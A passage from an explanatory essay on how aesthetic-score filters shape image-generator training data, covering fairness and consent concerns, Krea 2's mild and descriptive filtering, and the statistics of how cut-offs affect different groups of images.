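Most of these corrections aim to keep pictures that a filter would otherwise remove. Taylor and colleagues warn that greater inclusion can itself cause harm, drawing on Anna Lauren Hoffmann's criticism of including marginalised communities in technologies that oppress them. One example is their concern about sexual images of women. At the time of their study, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make such images of women and girls without their consent.

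Artists face a similar problem. A filter that keeps more work from a neglected tradition may help a generator depict that tradition properly, but it may also help the generator compete with the tradition's artists.

Equal representation is therefore an incomplete test of a correction. A correction could keep the same share of every group's images and still be unfair to the people who appear in them or made them, if those people never agreed to their use. But leaving a group out has drawbacks too, since generators already depict some communities poorly. Obtaining consent would address part of this conflict, but none of the corrections to the scores does this.

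### A filter that removes only the worst images

Developers can fairly reply that they need some automatic filter. At three seconds per image, checking a billion images would take one person more than 400 years of full-time work. Personal ratings and careful manual descriptions are impossible at that scale.

As a compromise, the Krea 2 team (Lee and colleagues) used aesthetic and quality scores only to drop extremely poor images, never to show the model high-scoring ones more often. They introduced these filters as the training resolution increased, after the model had begun to learn from a broader collection.

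For other problems, they looked for specific defects. When an early model kept producing flat backgrounds and strange borders, they measured features such as the share of black or white pixels and removed the images that caused the problem. For defects that were harder to measure, they had a large vision-language model label examples, then trained a much smaller model to find the same defects across the whole collection. This is close to what Taylor and colleagues propose, because a label such as "has a border" describes the image, unlike a score of 4.2. It also shows that descriptive filters can work on billions of images.

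Mild filtering greatly reduces the effect of a small bias. Suppose one group of images scored 0.2 standard deviations higher than another. A cut-off of 6.5 would keep the higher-scoring group's images about twice as often as the other group's. A filter that removed only the bottom 2.3% of the lower-scoring group would keep them only about 1% more often.

Even a mild filter can discard a large share of a category that scores far below the rest. If some kind of picture scored 1.5 standard deviations lower, a filter that removed 2.3% of ordinary images would remove 31% of that kind. Curators therefore need to check what the filter discards from each category and set a separate cut-off where the losses are high.

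Lee and colleagues report that Krea 2, which was trained on mildly filtered data, ranked among the top ten image generators on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. A model can therefore be popular with mild filtering, but they don't compare Krea 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on strictly filtered data, and many other choices could explain its success.

Krea 2's training also returns to a general aesthetic score at the end, as the main reward in reinforcement learning. The developers had to counter the score's narrowing effect in a related language model that turns short prompts into detailed ones. They rewarded this model when its prompts led to varied pictures as well as good ones. When they made the reward for variety too small, the pictures quickly became more alike.
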